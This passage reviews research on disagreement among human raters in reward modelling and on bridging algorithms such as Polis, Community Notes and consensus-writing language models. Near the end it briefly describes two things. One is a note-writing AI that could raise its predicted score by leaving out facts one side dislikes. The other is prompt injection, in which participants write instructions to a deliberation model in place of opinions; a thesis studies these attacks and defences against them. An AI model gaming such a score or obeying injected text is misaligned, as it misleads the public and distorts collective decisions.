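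Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The rewards rank answers by average benefit if the hidden differences between raters affect every answer in the same random way, but this condition fails for the Pell Grant, which matters far more to some students than to others. The researchers do not conclude that strong preferences should always win, since serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

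### Learning a range of rewards

Their proposal is to have the reward model predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version, it predicts a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

*P*(A preferred to B) = Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B)/√(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One pair of answers can't reveal the spread. A 60% win rate fits a gap of 0.25 between the means with a combined spread of 1, and equally a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. But a divisive answer gives itself away over many comparisons, because it often loses to poor answers and often beats excellent ones.

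Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which standard applied to which pair. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in rewards for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between the standards without needing labels for them.

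They then scored each answer at the first percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best of the new models did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower.

This way of scoring penalises answers that people disagree about. This works well when they disagree about instructions for a crime, but on a political question it could favour an evasive answer that everyone finds mediocre over a frank one that most people like and a few strongly dislike.

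### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that developers use to train reward models. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed on which answer was better, unless every rater had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

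They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair can fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request was unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
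| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

People disagree mainly about how long an answer should be and how it should look, and most of these disagreements have little to do with moral or political values. Values matter more in the rows on safety and refusals, such as when one answer rejects all physical punishment of pets and the other explains which kinds are acceptable.

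The row on mistakes comes closest to measuring rater error, but it counts mistakes in the answers rather than by the raters. One rater may have missed a false statement, or two raters may have noticed it and differed on how much it mattered. The percentages are also rough, because Zhang and colleagues worked from 100 pairs of answers that raters disagreed on in each dataset and checked their categories on 50 more. The three researchers who did the checking agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement.

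How much disagreement a study finds depends heavily on how it defines disagreement. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. They found disagreement in 85% of cases, but they counted any difference, even a 4 and a 5 for the same answer. Some differences followed group lines. For example, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower than women's.

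Safety ratings are the most likely to reflect values. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more safety ratings per item than is usual. They asked 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity to judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, about 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

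A safety expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority did not. The experts came from the team that writes the rules for raters, so they may have noticed real dangers that the public missed, or they may have applied a stricter company policy.

Aroyo and colleagues could not tell how much of the disagreement was sincere and how much came from mistakes or badly designed questions. They removed people who answered suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but someone could honestly think that all 350 conversations were safe. Most projects have only three to five raters per item, so the result depends partly on who happens to be chosen. If 60% of the public would call a conversation safe, most of a random panel of five will still call it unsafe about 32% of the time.

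Some raters may have no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between stable preferences, weak preferences that depend on the context, and choices that people make only because someone asked. A 60–40 split among raters could include all three.

### Reward models and model judges on divided items

When raters are divided over which of two answers is better, a reward model should ideally give both similar rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't. They trained one on the combined five-point scores in HelpSteer2. The average gap between the two answers' rewards was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better answer, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.22 when they were divided. Among the divided pairs, the gap rose to 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

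A small gap in reward also didn't help find the divided pairs. A strongly divided pair had a smaller gap than another pair 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip. Reward models that predicted a distribution did better, identifying the divided pair up to 65% of the time, but a developer who used them to find divisive answers would still make many mistakes.

Developers increasingly use language models to compare answers, and these model judges also tend to pick a winner. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a model judge picked a winner for 74% of the pairs in MultiPref that divided raters and 73% of the pairs that raters agreed on. When raters were divided over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

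More recent work finds that model judges do worst where people's opinions differ most. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, with three human raters on questions about culture. On answer quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On two more subjective standards, it was only 58% and 66% as high. The models also agreed with one another more than with people, so a panel of model judges can largely agree and still miss how humans differ.

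The usual way to test a model judge can hide this problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that comparing judges with pooled human labels often makes them appear to match or beat people. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality plus a random error that varies as much as the quality does, so any two raters have a correlation of 0.5. A model judge exactly as accurate as one rater will have a correlation of 0.61 with the average of three, because averaging cancels some of their errors. The judge seems better than a human only because it was compared with an average, while the human was compared with one other rater.

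Reasoning models may have particular trouble predicting disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict, for example, what share of people would call a post hateful or prefer one chatbot answer to another. They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models of the same size. On the items people disagreed about most, the reasoning models predicted better in only 9 of 50 comparisons.

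Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two types of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the written guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it in the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. But neither type did well. The minority on these items was always between a third and a half, so a guess of 50% every time would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged over model sizes, both types were off by 19 to 29 points. (The models did not know that the researchers had picked divided items.)

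### Five raters and one comment

A model can also learn to predict disagreement. Suppose five raters decide whether a comment is toxic. Three say yes and two say no. A majority vote would label the comment "toxic". A soft label records both shares, 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "not toxic", and the model trains to predict them.

Cross-entropy and Manhattan distance are two of several ways to score such a prediction, and lower is better for both. If *p* is the real share for each answer and *q* is the predicted share, cross-entropy is −Σ *p* ln *q* and the Manhattan distance is Σ |*p* − *q*|.

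| Predicted share for "toxic" | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 0.8 |

Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence severely, which can be useful in training. But its scores are hard to compare across items, because even a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on this comment. If all five raters had said "toxic", a prediction of 0.6 would have scored 0.51. Lower scores are better, so a poor prediction on an item the raters agree on can score better than a perfect one on an item that divides them.

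The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition replaced cross-entropy for this kind of reason (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). It used the Manhattan distance for yes-or-no questions and the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the answers are, for answers on a scale. If everyone gives a 5, predicting that everyone gives a 4 results in a Wasserstein distance of 1, and predicting that everyone gives a 1 results in a distance of 4. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases.

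The Manhattan distance also has a flaw when systems are trained to minimise it. Suppose 90% of people would say that a reply is not ironic. A random panel of five will be unanimous 59% of the time, so predicting that nobody will dissent gives the lowest expected distance, 0.2, compared with about 0.24 for the correct prediction of 90%. Training on this score with few raters per item can therefore teach a system to ignore small minorities, although the score is meant to reward systems that represent them. One team trained directly on the Manhattan distance for the irony task and tied for first place on it.

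Fifteen teams submitted predictions for at least one of four tasks, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. On irony, the overall winner had an average Manhattan distance of 0.42, which means its predicted share of raters who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Always predicting the most common distribution gave a distance of 0.52, or about 26 points.

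In a second part of the competition, systems had to predict each rater's own label. The winner got 29% of the irony labels wrong, hardly better than the 32% from always giving the most common label. On paraphrases, the best team's average error was 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for the same simple strategy. But the irony data had 506 raters, while the same four people rated all the paraphrases and also wrote explanations that the best teams used. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether the systems could predict the labels of new raters.

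The three best teams all predicted each rater's labels first and then combined the predictions into soft labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who came second overall, gave a language model ten earlier labels from each rater and asked it how that person would label a new text (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). The winning team found that such examples helped a lot, while adding the raters' demographic details made almost no difference.

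### The right split with the wrong camps

A model can predict every soft label perfectly without any information about who disagrees with whom, just as the forum's vote totals on page layout and tabs did not show which question divided fixed groups. Suppose the five raters also split three to two on a second comment. The two who say no might be Dev and Ella again, which would suggest two camps, or Ana and Ben, which would not. The soft labels for both comments are 0.6 and 0.4 in either case.

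The same problem affects reward models. Halpern and colleagues propose training several, so that for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. They prove that a fairly small set can come close to this without including reward models that represent extreme views. Their method uses no information about who gave which rating. They acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of raters fit the same shares, so they accept any set of reward models that matches and don't try to reconstruct the real groups of raters.

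That is enough if a chatbot only needs to show the range of opinion on one question. But Halpern and colleagues also suggest training a separate language model on each reward model and letting users choose among them. Each of these models would answer many questions, and some might combine opinions that no real person holds together. A researcher who used them as a simulated public could wrongly conclude that the public is split into two hostile camps, or miss a real split.

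Keeping an anonymous ID for each rater in the data would help, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that developers release each rater's choices separately. Halpern and colleagues work without rater identities because sorting people by age or politics explains only part of how they differ, and small groups provide too little data. These are good arguments against using fixed demographic groups, but not against recording which ratings came from the same person.

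### Raising agreement by removing disagreement

Many developers treat items that raters disagree on as bad data and remove them. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to get the full ratings to study those samples.

There is a reasonable case for treating disagreement among raters as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models memorise the errors in noisy labels, and that language models then exploit those errors to get high rewards for poor answers. It estimates that label noise in common datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%. The highest estimates are hard to interpret, because the method may have counted real differences of taste as errors.

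Careful filtering can fix many labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a procedure that keeps a pair's label if two reward models agree with it and reverses the label if they don't. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals, so most of the reversed labels seem to have been wrong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only logically inconsistent labels and models the remaining variation. But its example shows only mild variation, with two raters who both call the first answer good but differ on whether the second is normal or bad. This doesn't help with two groups of raters who want opposite answers.

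Removing every item without full agreement among raters can still leave questions that divide the public, even though the filtered data shows 100% agreement. Suppose the public is split 60–40 on an item and three people chosen at random rate it. They will be unanimous 28% of the time, so the filter will keep 28% of such items. In 23% of the items it keeps, all three raters will be from the minority, and the less popular answer will be the only label.

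Ali and colleagues tested several ways of handling disagreement by training seven small models to write less toxic answers. GPT-4o mini rated toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| The average for each item | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

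They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But part of the gap arises simply because raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the items, which left the last method with far less data. Averaging also worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average hides disagreement (ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three 3s). The benefit may therefore come more from using everyone's ratings, including how strongly each rater felt, than from preserving the disagreement itself.

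A developer can also raise agreement by rewriting the guidelines. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, most disagreements about length will disappear from the data. A 60–40 split might become 95–5, which raises the reward gap from 0.41 to 2.9, although no rater has changed their mind. The higher agreement only shows that raters can follow a rule, so if the developer takes it as evidence that users now want the same thing, this is a causal failure under Goodhart's law.

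Clear rules are still often better than a poll of raters. A chatbot needs a consistent policy on dangerous requests, and a company may reasonably decide that it should refuse whenever a substantial minority of raters sees a serious risk. A vote also shouldn't settle whether a calculation is correct. The developer can choose a rule openly and keep the original ratings, so that others can see how many raters' judgments the rule overrides.

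Zhang and colleagues make a good case for removing divided items from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on a model judge. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always favoured the answer that complied. When a model asked what the user meant by an unclear request, it lost five times out of six. A model that follows a sensible policy of refusing or asking would therefore get a lower score. But without these prompts, the benchmark no longer tests how models handle requests that divide people, so developers would need a separate test for that.

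Outsiders can rarely check which of these choices a developer has made. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

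## Ranking by agreement across opposed groups: Polis and Community Notes

A reward model trained on pooled choices lets a majority of raters outvote everyone else. Bridging is meant to avoid this by ranking items according to their approval among people who usually disagree. Its supporters mostly propose it as a replacement for engagement ranking, in which a platform shows people the posts they are most likely to reply to, share or spend time on.

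### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested the effects of engagement ranking on Twitter. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

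The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
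| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The algorithm had a modest effect on partisanship and a large effect on anger. If the values are normally distributed, the difference of 0.24 in partisanship moves the average from the 50th percentile of the chronological timeline to about the 59th, and the difference of 0.75 in anger moves it to about the 77th. Users also liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it, so it was not simply showing them what they said they wanted.

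One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each person valued most from the roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but almost entirely because the new ranking dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Asking each person separately can therefore give everyone a pleasant feed without finding anything both sides value.

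The experiment measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues note that longer experiments with the Facebook and Instagram algorithms found no significant effect on people's hostility to the other party.

### Polis: multiplying agreement across groups

Polis is open-source software for public consultations. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, one at a time, and can add their own. Taiwan used it to consult people on how to regulate Uber, and Anthropic used it with about 1,000 Americans to draft principles for a language model.

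Most people vote on only some of the statements. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations. The medians were 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes, so a typical conversation has about a quarter of the votes it would have if everyone voted on everything. Polis turns these votes into opinion groups in three steps:

1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement.
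2. It reduces each row to a point on a two-dimensional map, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most.
3. It divides the points into between two and five groups, so that each person is near the centre of their group.

Polis then estimates how likely each group's members are to agree with a statement. If *A* members agreed and *S* members voted, including those who passed, the estimate is (*A* + 1)/(*S* + 2). This smoothing prevents a single vote from counting as unanimity: one agreement out of one vote gives 2/3, and 90 out of 100 gives 0.89. The statement's group-informed consensus is the product of all the groups' estimates. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes high-scoring statements as those with a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group.

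The table shows three statements in a conversation with two equally large groups, each with so many votes that the smoothing makes no difference.

| Agreement in group A / group B | Overall agreement | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 20% | 55% | 0.18 |
| 60% / 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 95% / 30% | 62.5% | 0.29 |

A plain vote would put the third statement first, but group-informed consensus favours the second, which has majority support on both sides.

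The product ignores group size. If group A has 900 members and group B has 100, the first statement has 83% support overall but still scores 0.18. This protects minorities, which is the purpose of the measure, but it equally protects any hundred people who vote alike for long enough to form a group.

### The same votes with different groups

The score also depends on how Polis divides people. Suppose a conversation has four equally large blocs, and agreement with two statements is as follows:

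| Statement | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Bloc 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a tram line | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Extend library hours | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |

If Polis puts blocs 1 and 2 in one group and blocs 3 and 4 in the other, the tram scores 0.18 and the library 0.36. If it instead groups bloc 1 with bloc 3 and bloc 2 with bloc 4, the same votes give the tram 0.30 and the library 0.20, which reverses their order.

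The groups Polis finds depend on the statements people have voted on. The organisers in Gelauff's collection wrote a median of 23 statements before voting began. If most of the opening statements are about transport, Polis will tend to find groups that disagree about transport, and will then rank highly the statements those groups agree on.

The number of groups is also uncertain. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, and each update starts from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations and rose in 33 of those. Neither number is necessarily right. Polis always looks for at least two groups, so, like the program that divided Twitter networks in two, it can split a population that has no real camps. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that some people may end up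 in a group whose centre is far from their own views, and suggests clustering methods that represent individuals more fairly.

Polis also decides which statement each person sees next, and its formula favours statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported gets 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected, if they are otherwise alike. That is a sensible way to look for consensus, but it means that a few early voters can keep a statement from reaching people who might have liked it. (Gelauff found that a bug gave all statements equal weight between March 2025 and July 2026.)

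### Community Notes: separating helpfulness from viewpoint

X's Community Notes applies bridging to fact-checking without dividing people into groups. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Meta adopted the same algorithm in 2025.

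Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the original paper by the team that built the system, give the formula. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

*predicted rating* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is a general term for how generous ratings are overall.
- *i*ᵤ, the rater's intercept, is higher for people who tend to rate notes as helpful.
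- *i*ₙ, the note's intercept, is higher for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The model estimates all the numbers from the ratings, with no information about what the scale means or where anyone belongs on it. It does this by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor, so it is five times as large for an intercept as for a viewpoint factor of the same size.

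For example, suppose that raters on one side have a viewpoint of 1 and those on the other have −1, and that *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.4 for everyone. If a note gets only "helpful" ratings, all from the first side, *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ has to make up the remaining 0.6. Any split fits the ratings equally well, so the model uses the one with the smallest total penalty, which is 0.5 for the viewpoint factor and 0.1 for the intercept. With equal penalties, each would get 0.3. If the viewpoint factor were instead penalised five times as heavily as the intercept, the intercept would get 0.5 and the note would look as if it had broad appeal.

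| Ratings from side 1 / side −1 | Note's intercept | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| All helpful / all helpful | 0.6 | 0 |
| All helpful / no ratings | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All helpful / all not helpful | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In this example, the model gives the note the same numbers whether raters on the other side reject it or don't rate it at all. The table assumes that the note has many ratings. If it has few, the penalty also pulls its numbers towards zero.

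A note counts as helpful, and X publishes it, if its intercept is at least 0.40. A note counts as "not helpful" if its intercept is −0.08 or below, and anything in between needs more ratings. These values are still current. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) runs X's open-source code with the same formula, penalties and thresholds. X has since added conditions, including a limit on how far a note's viewpoint can be from zero and a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side.

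Community Notes penalises uneven support less than Polis does. In the example, if both sides cast many ratings, the note's intercept is the average of their two mean ratings, minus 0.4. A note with mean ratings of 1 and 0.6 therefore gets the same intercept, 0.40, as one with 0.8 and 0.8. Polis's product would rank the second note higher, with 0.64 against 0.60. Under both rules, the number of people on each side makes no difference.

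Early tests suggested that bridging selected better notes than voting. Twitter's first rule required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by that rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the bridging algorithm, the figure was 41%. Republicans in particular found these notes more helpful.

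### Few notes, and late ones

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta publishes 6% and has concluded that its system is too slow and too easily manipulated to expand to more countries.

The studies Laprevotte cites found that published notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. But they also found that notes tended to appear after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had happened. A note that appears at that point and halves the remaining engagement prevents only about 10% of the total.

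Part of the delay comes from the penalty on intercepts. Laprevotte shows that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note. If *r* is the average rating left over after the model accounts for the raters and their viewpoints, a note with *k* ratings has an intercept of

*i*ₙ = *r* × *k*/(*k* + 8.97)

A note with an *r* of 0.6 reaches only 0.32 after 10 ratings and needs 18 to pass 0.40. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were waiting for more ratings and had met the algorithm's other main conditions. About a third of them would eventually pass if they kept getting ratings as good as the ones they had. Many never will, because 44% of the older notes in this group got no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

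Wojcik and colleagues chose this caution because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one. Laprevotte argues that X could be less cautious without publishing worse notes. The proposed rule publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. Applied to 857,256 past notes, the rule would have published 75% of the notes that X did, a median of 0.9 hours earlier, plus 35,945 others. Raters whom X had sampled, and who had not sought out the notes, liked the additional notes about as much as the ones that only X's rule would publish.

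That test used ratings people had already given, but publishing a note earlier would change its later ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes published between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note appeared, it received many more ratings. Raters who usually agreed with its author became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more negative. Publication therefore helped to break up the consensus that the bridging score had measured.

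Notes on posts about health or politics, and on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear. Some disappearances may have been corrections, since a note that passes on a few early ratings can prove poor when more people see it. Chuai and colleagues also could not tell sincere objections from organised ones. But a note was not necessarily a mistake if it disappeared because opponents of its message noticed it.

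### Disputes that the scale leaves out

The share of notes that X publishes varies widely by subject. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, sorted notes by keywords and calculated the following rates:

| Subject | Notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
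| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Bridging works best when people's politics have little effect on how they rate a note. Almost everyone wants to know that a cryptocurrency giveaway is fake, but an accurate note about immigration can go unpublished because one side dislikes what it implies. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) argues that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising topics. Leaving a note unpublished can also do harm, because research cited by Andreou and Sirivianos found that putting warnings on some false headlines makes those without warnings look more accurate.

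Andreou and Sirivianos also tested whether one viewpoint scale is enough. They refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one. The first scale roughly matched left and right. The second separated notes on COVID and Ukraine from those on other subjects, and they interpret it as trust in institutions. Adding the second scale reduced the error in predicting new ratings by 6%, while a third made almost no further difference.

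The second scale is strongly related to publication. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. A note that Democrats and Republicans rate similarly can thus go unpublished because people who trust public health agencies like it and people who distrust them don't.

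A second scale would show why these notes were failing, but would not by itself get them published, because their intercepts were low in both versions of the model. X would then have to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough or whether a note must bridge both divides, a stricter rule than the present one. X's team has a reason to keep one scale. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), most of whom work on Community Notes, warn that with more scales the model might start to bridge differences in taste, such as whether people like humour in a note.

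Adding more scales does not help with posts that nobody has written a note about. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on participation in different languages, points out that bridging does not correct this omission. Small languages also have too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.3 million. X published 7.8% of the Greek-script notes, compared with 10.9% of notes overall, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings.

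### Coordinated raters

Community Notes infers raters' viewpoints only from their past ratings, so a group of accounts can pretend to disagree with one another on most notes and then agree on the one they want published. Selvam and colleagues simulated this using X's public data. With fewer than ten added ratings, they could push as many as 10.7% of recent notes with below-average scores over the threshold. They could not do this with any note that X already classed as "not helpful".

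They also found that in rare cases a "not helpful" rating raises a note's score. Suppose a note's raters are all on the left and like it, and someone much further left rates it "not helpful". The model's estimate of the note's appeal then increases towards the right, which raises the estimate for people in the middle. Conversely, Laprevotte shows that a "helpful" rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can lower its score.

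The simulation covered only the core formula. Selvam and colleagues reply that X also looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often, and checks each note's score without the most active raters. As part of the same research, X added a check that recalculates the score from ratings X has requested, so that attackers cannot simply choose which note to target. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of accounts for each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts.

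Suppressing a note takes less planning than faking a consensus, because a note needs support from both sides and a campaign only has to turn one side against it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note had reached helpful status after about three hours and lost it within about a day. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another, but they do not show how many subscribers responded.

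Raters can also act strategically without coordinating. In the version Wojcik and colleagues describe, the system ignored people whose early ratings matched the eventual outcome less than 66% of the time. This filters out careless raters, but it also gives people a reason to rate notes the way they expect others to. A rater with an unusual but well-founded view could lose influence by reporting it honestly.

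### Notes written by AI

Since July 2025, X has let outside developers connect language models that propose notes. People still do all the rating. More notes could correct more misleading posts, and a model can write one within minutes. But the same raters then have to cover more notes. Laprevotte's formula gives a note with an *r* of 0.6 and 24 ratings an intercept of 0.44, so it passes easily. If the number of notes doubles and this note gets only 12 ratings, its intercept is 0.34 and it stays hidden.

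A language model can also learn what raters like. Laprevotte describes a system that combines several proposed notes into a "supernote" and scores it with a model trained to predict helpfulness. Its developers had found that 91% of posts with proposed notes never display one. Because the score rewards notes that raters on both sides will accept, the system could raise it by writing clear, neutral notes with good sources, which would benefit everyone, or by leaving out a fact that one side dislikes.

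In one study, medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID vaccines to be accurate, which defenders can cite as evidence that accuracy and bridging have gone together so far. But the study predates AI note writers, and nobody was then producing notes in bulk to maximise a predicted score.

### Language models that write the consensus

Polis and Community Notes can only choose among texts that someone has proposed. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, which writes new ones. Each member of a group gives an opinion on a question in their own words, and a language model drafts several group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks one. The members then criticise the chosen draft, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

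Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this process makes only the choice among drafts fair. If every draft omits a minority's main concern, no vote among them can restore it. They instead build fairness into the writing. They represent each person with a language model that has that person's opinion in its instructions or training. The system then builds the statement a word or part of a word at a time, searching for the text whose lowest probability under any person's model is as high as possible. In their tests, these statements fit the least satisfied person's model better than the Habermas Machine's statements did.

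Another of their methods maximises the product of everyone's scores, much like group-informed consensus, but it chooses probabilities for several statements instead of a single winner. Suppose 60 people want one statement, 40 want another, and neither group sees any value in the other's. The method picks the first with 60% probability and the second with 40%. No group could then do better by taking its share of the probability and allocating it separately. Blair and Larson describe this as agreement on the random outcome, which is a much weaker consensus than agreement on a text.

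Systems that read free text are also open to an attack that vote counts are not, because a participant can write instructions to the model in place of an opinion. A single contribution of this kind might be enough to fake a consensus, which takes several accounts on Community Notes. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated such attacks with data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. Their success depended on how evenly opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. The thesis also tests defences, such as detecting suspicious text and converting opinions into a structured form before the model writes anything.

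### Agreement or vagueness?

A vague statement can score well in any system that rewards agreement across groups. On Polis, "The city should improve traffic while respecting residents" might win 95% support in both groups and score 0.90, while "Close the high street to cars at weekends" might win 60% in both and score 0.36. The council would learn far more about what people would accept from the second statement.

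Blair and Larson's score, as they define it, has a similar bias. It adds up the log probabilities of each piece of text, which are never positive, so adding words can never raise the score. If the least satisfied person's model gives each word a probability of 0.2, a five-word statement scores about −8 and a twenty-word one about −32. Without a correction for length, the score favours short platitudes over detailed compromises.

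Agreement is already common on Polis. Gelauff found that 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Of the statements participants wrote, 84% won majority support, compared with 70% of those organisers wrote before voting began. Participants may be better at finding common ground, or they may have learned to write statements that nobody could object to, and the votes would look the same either way.

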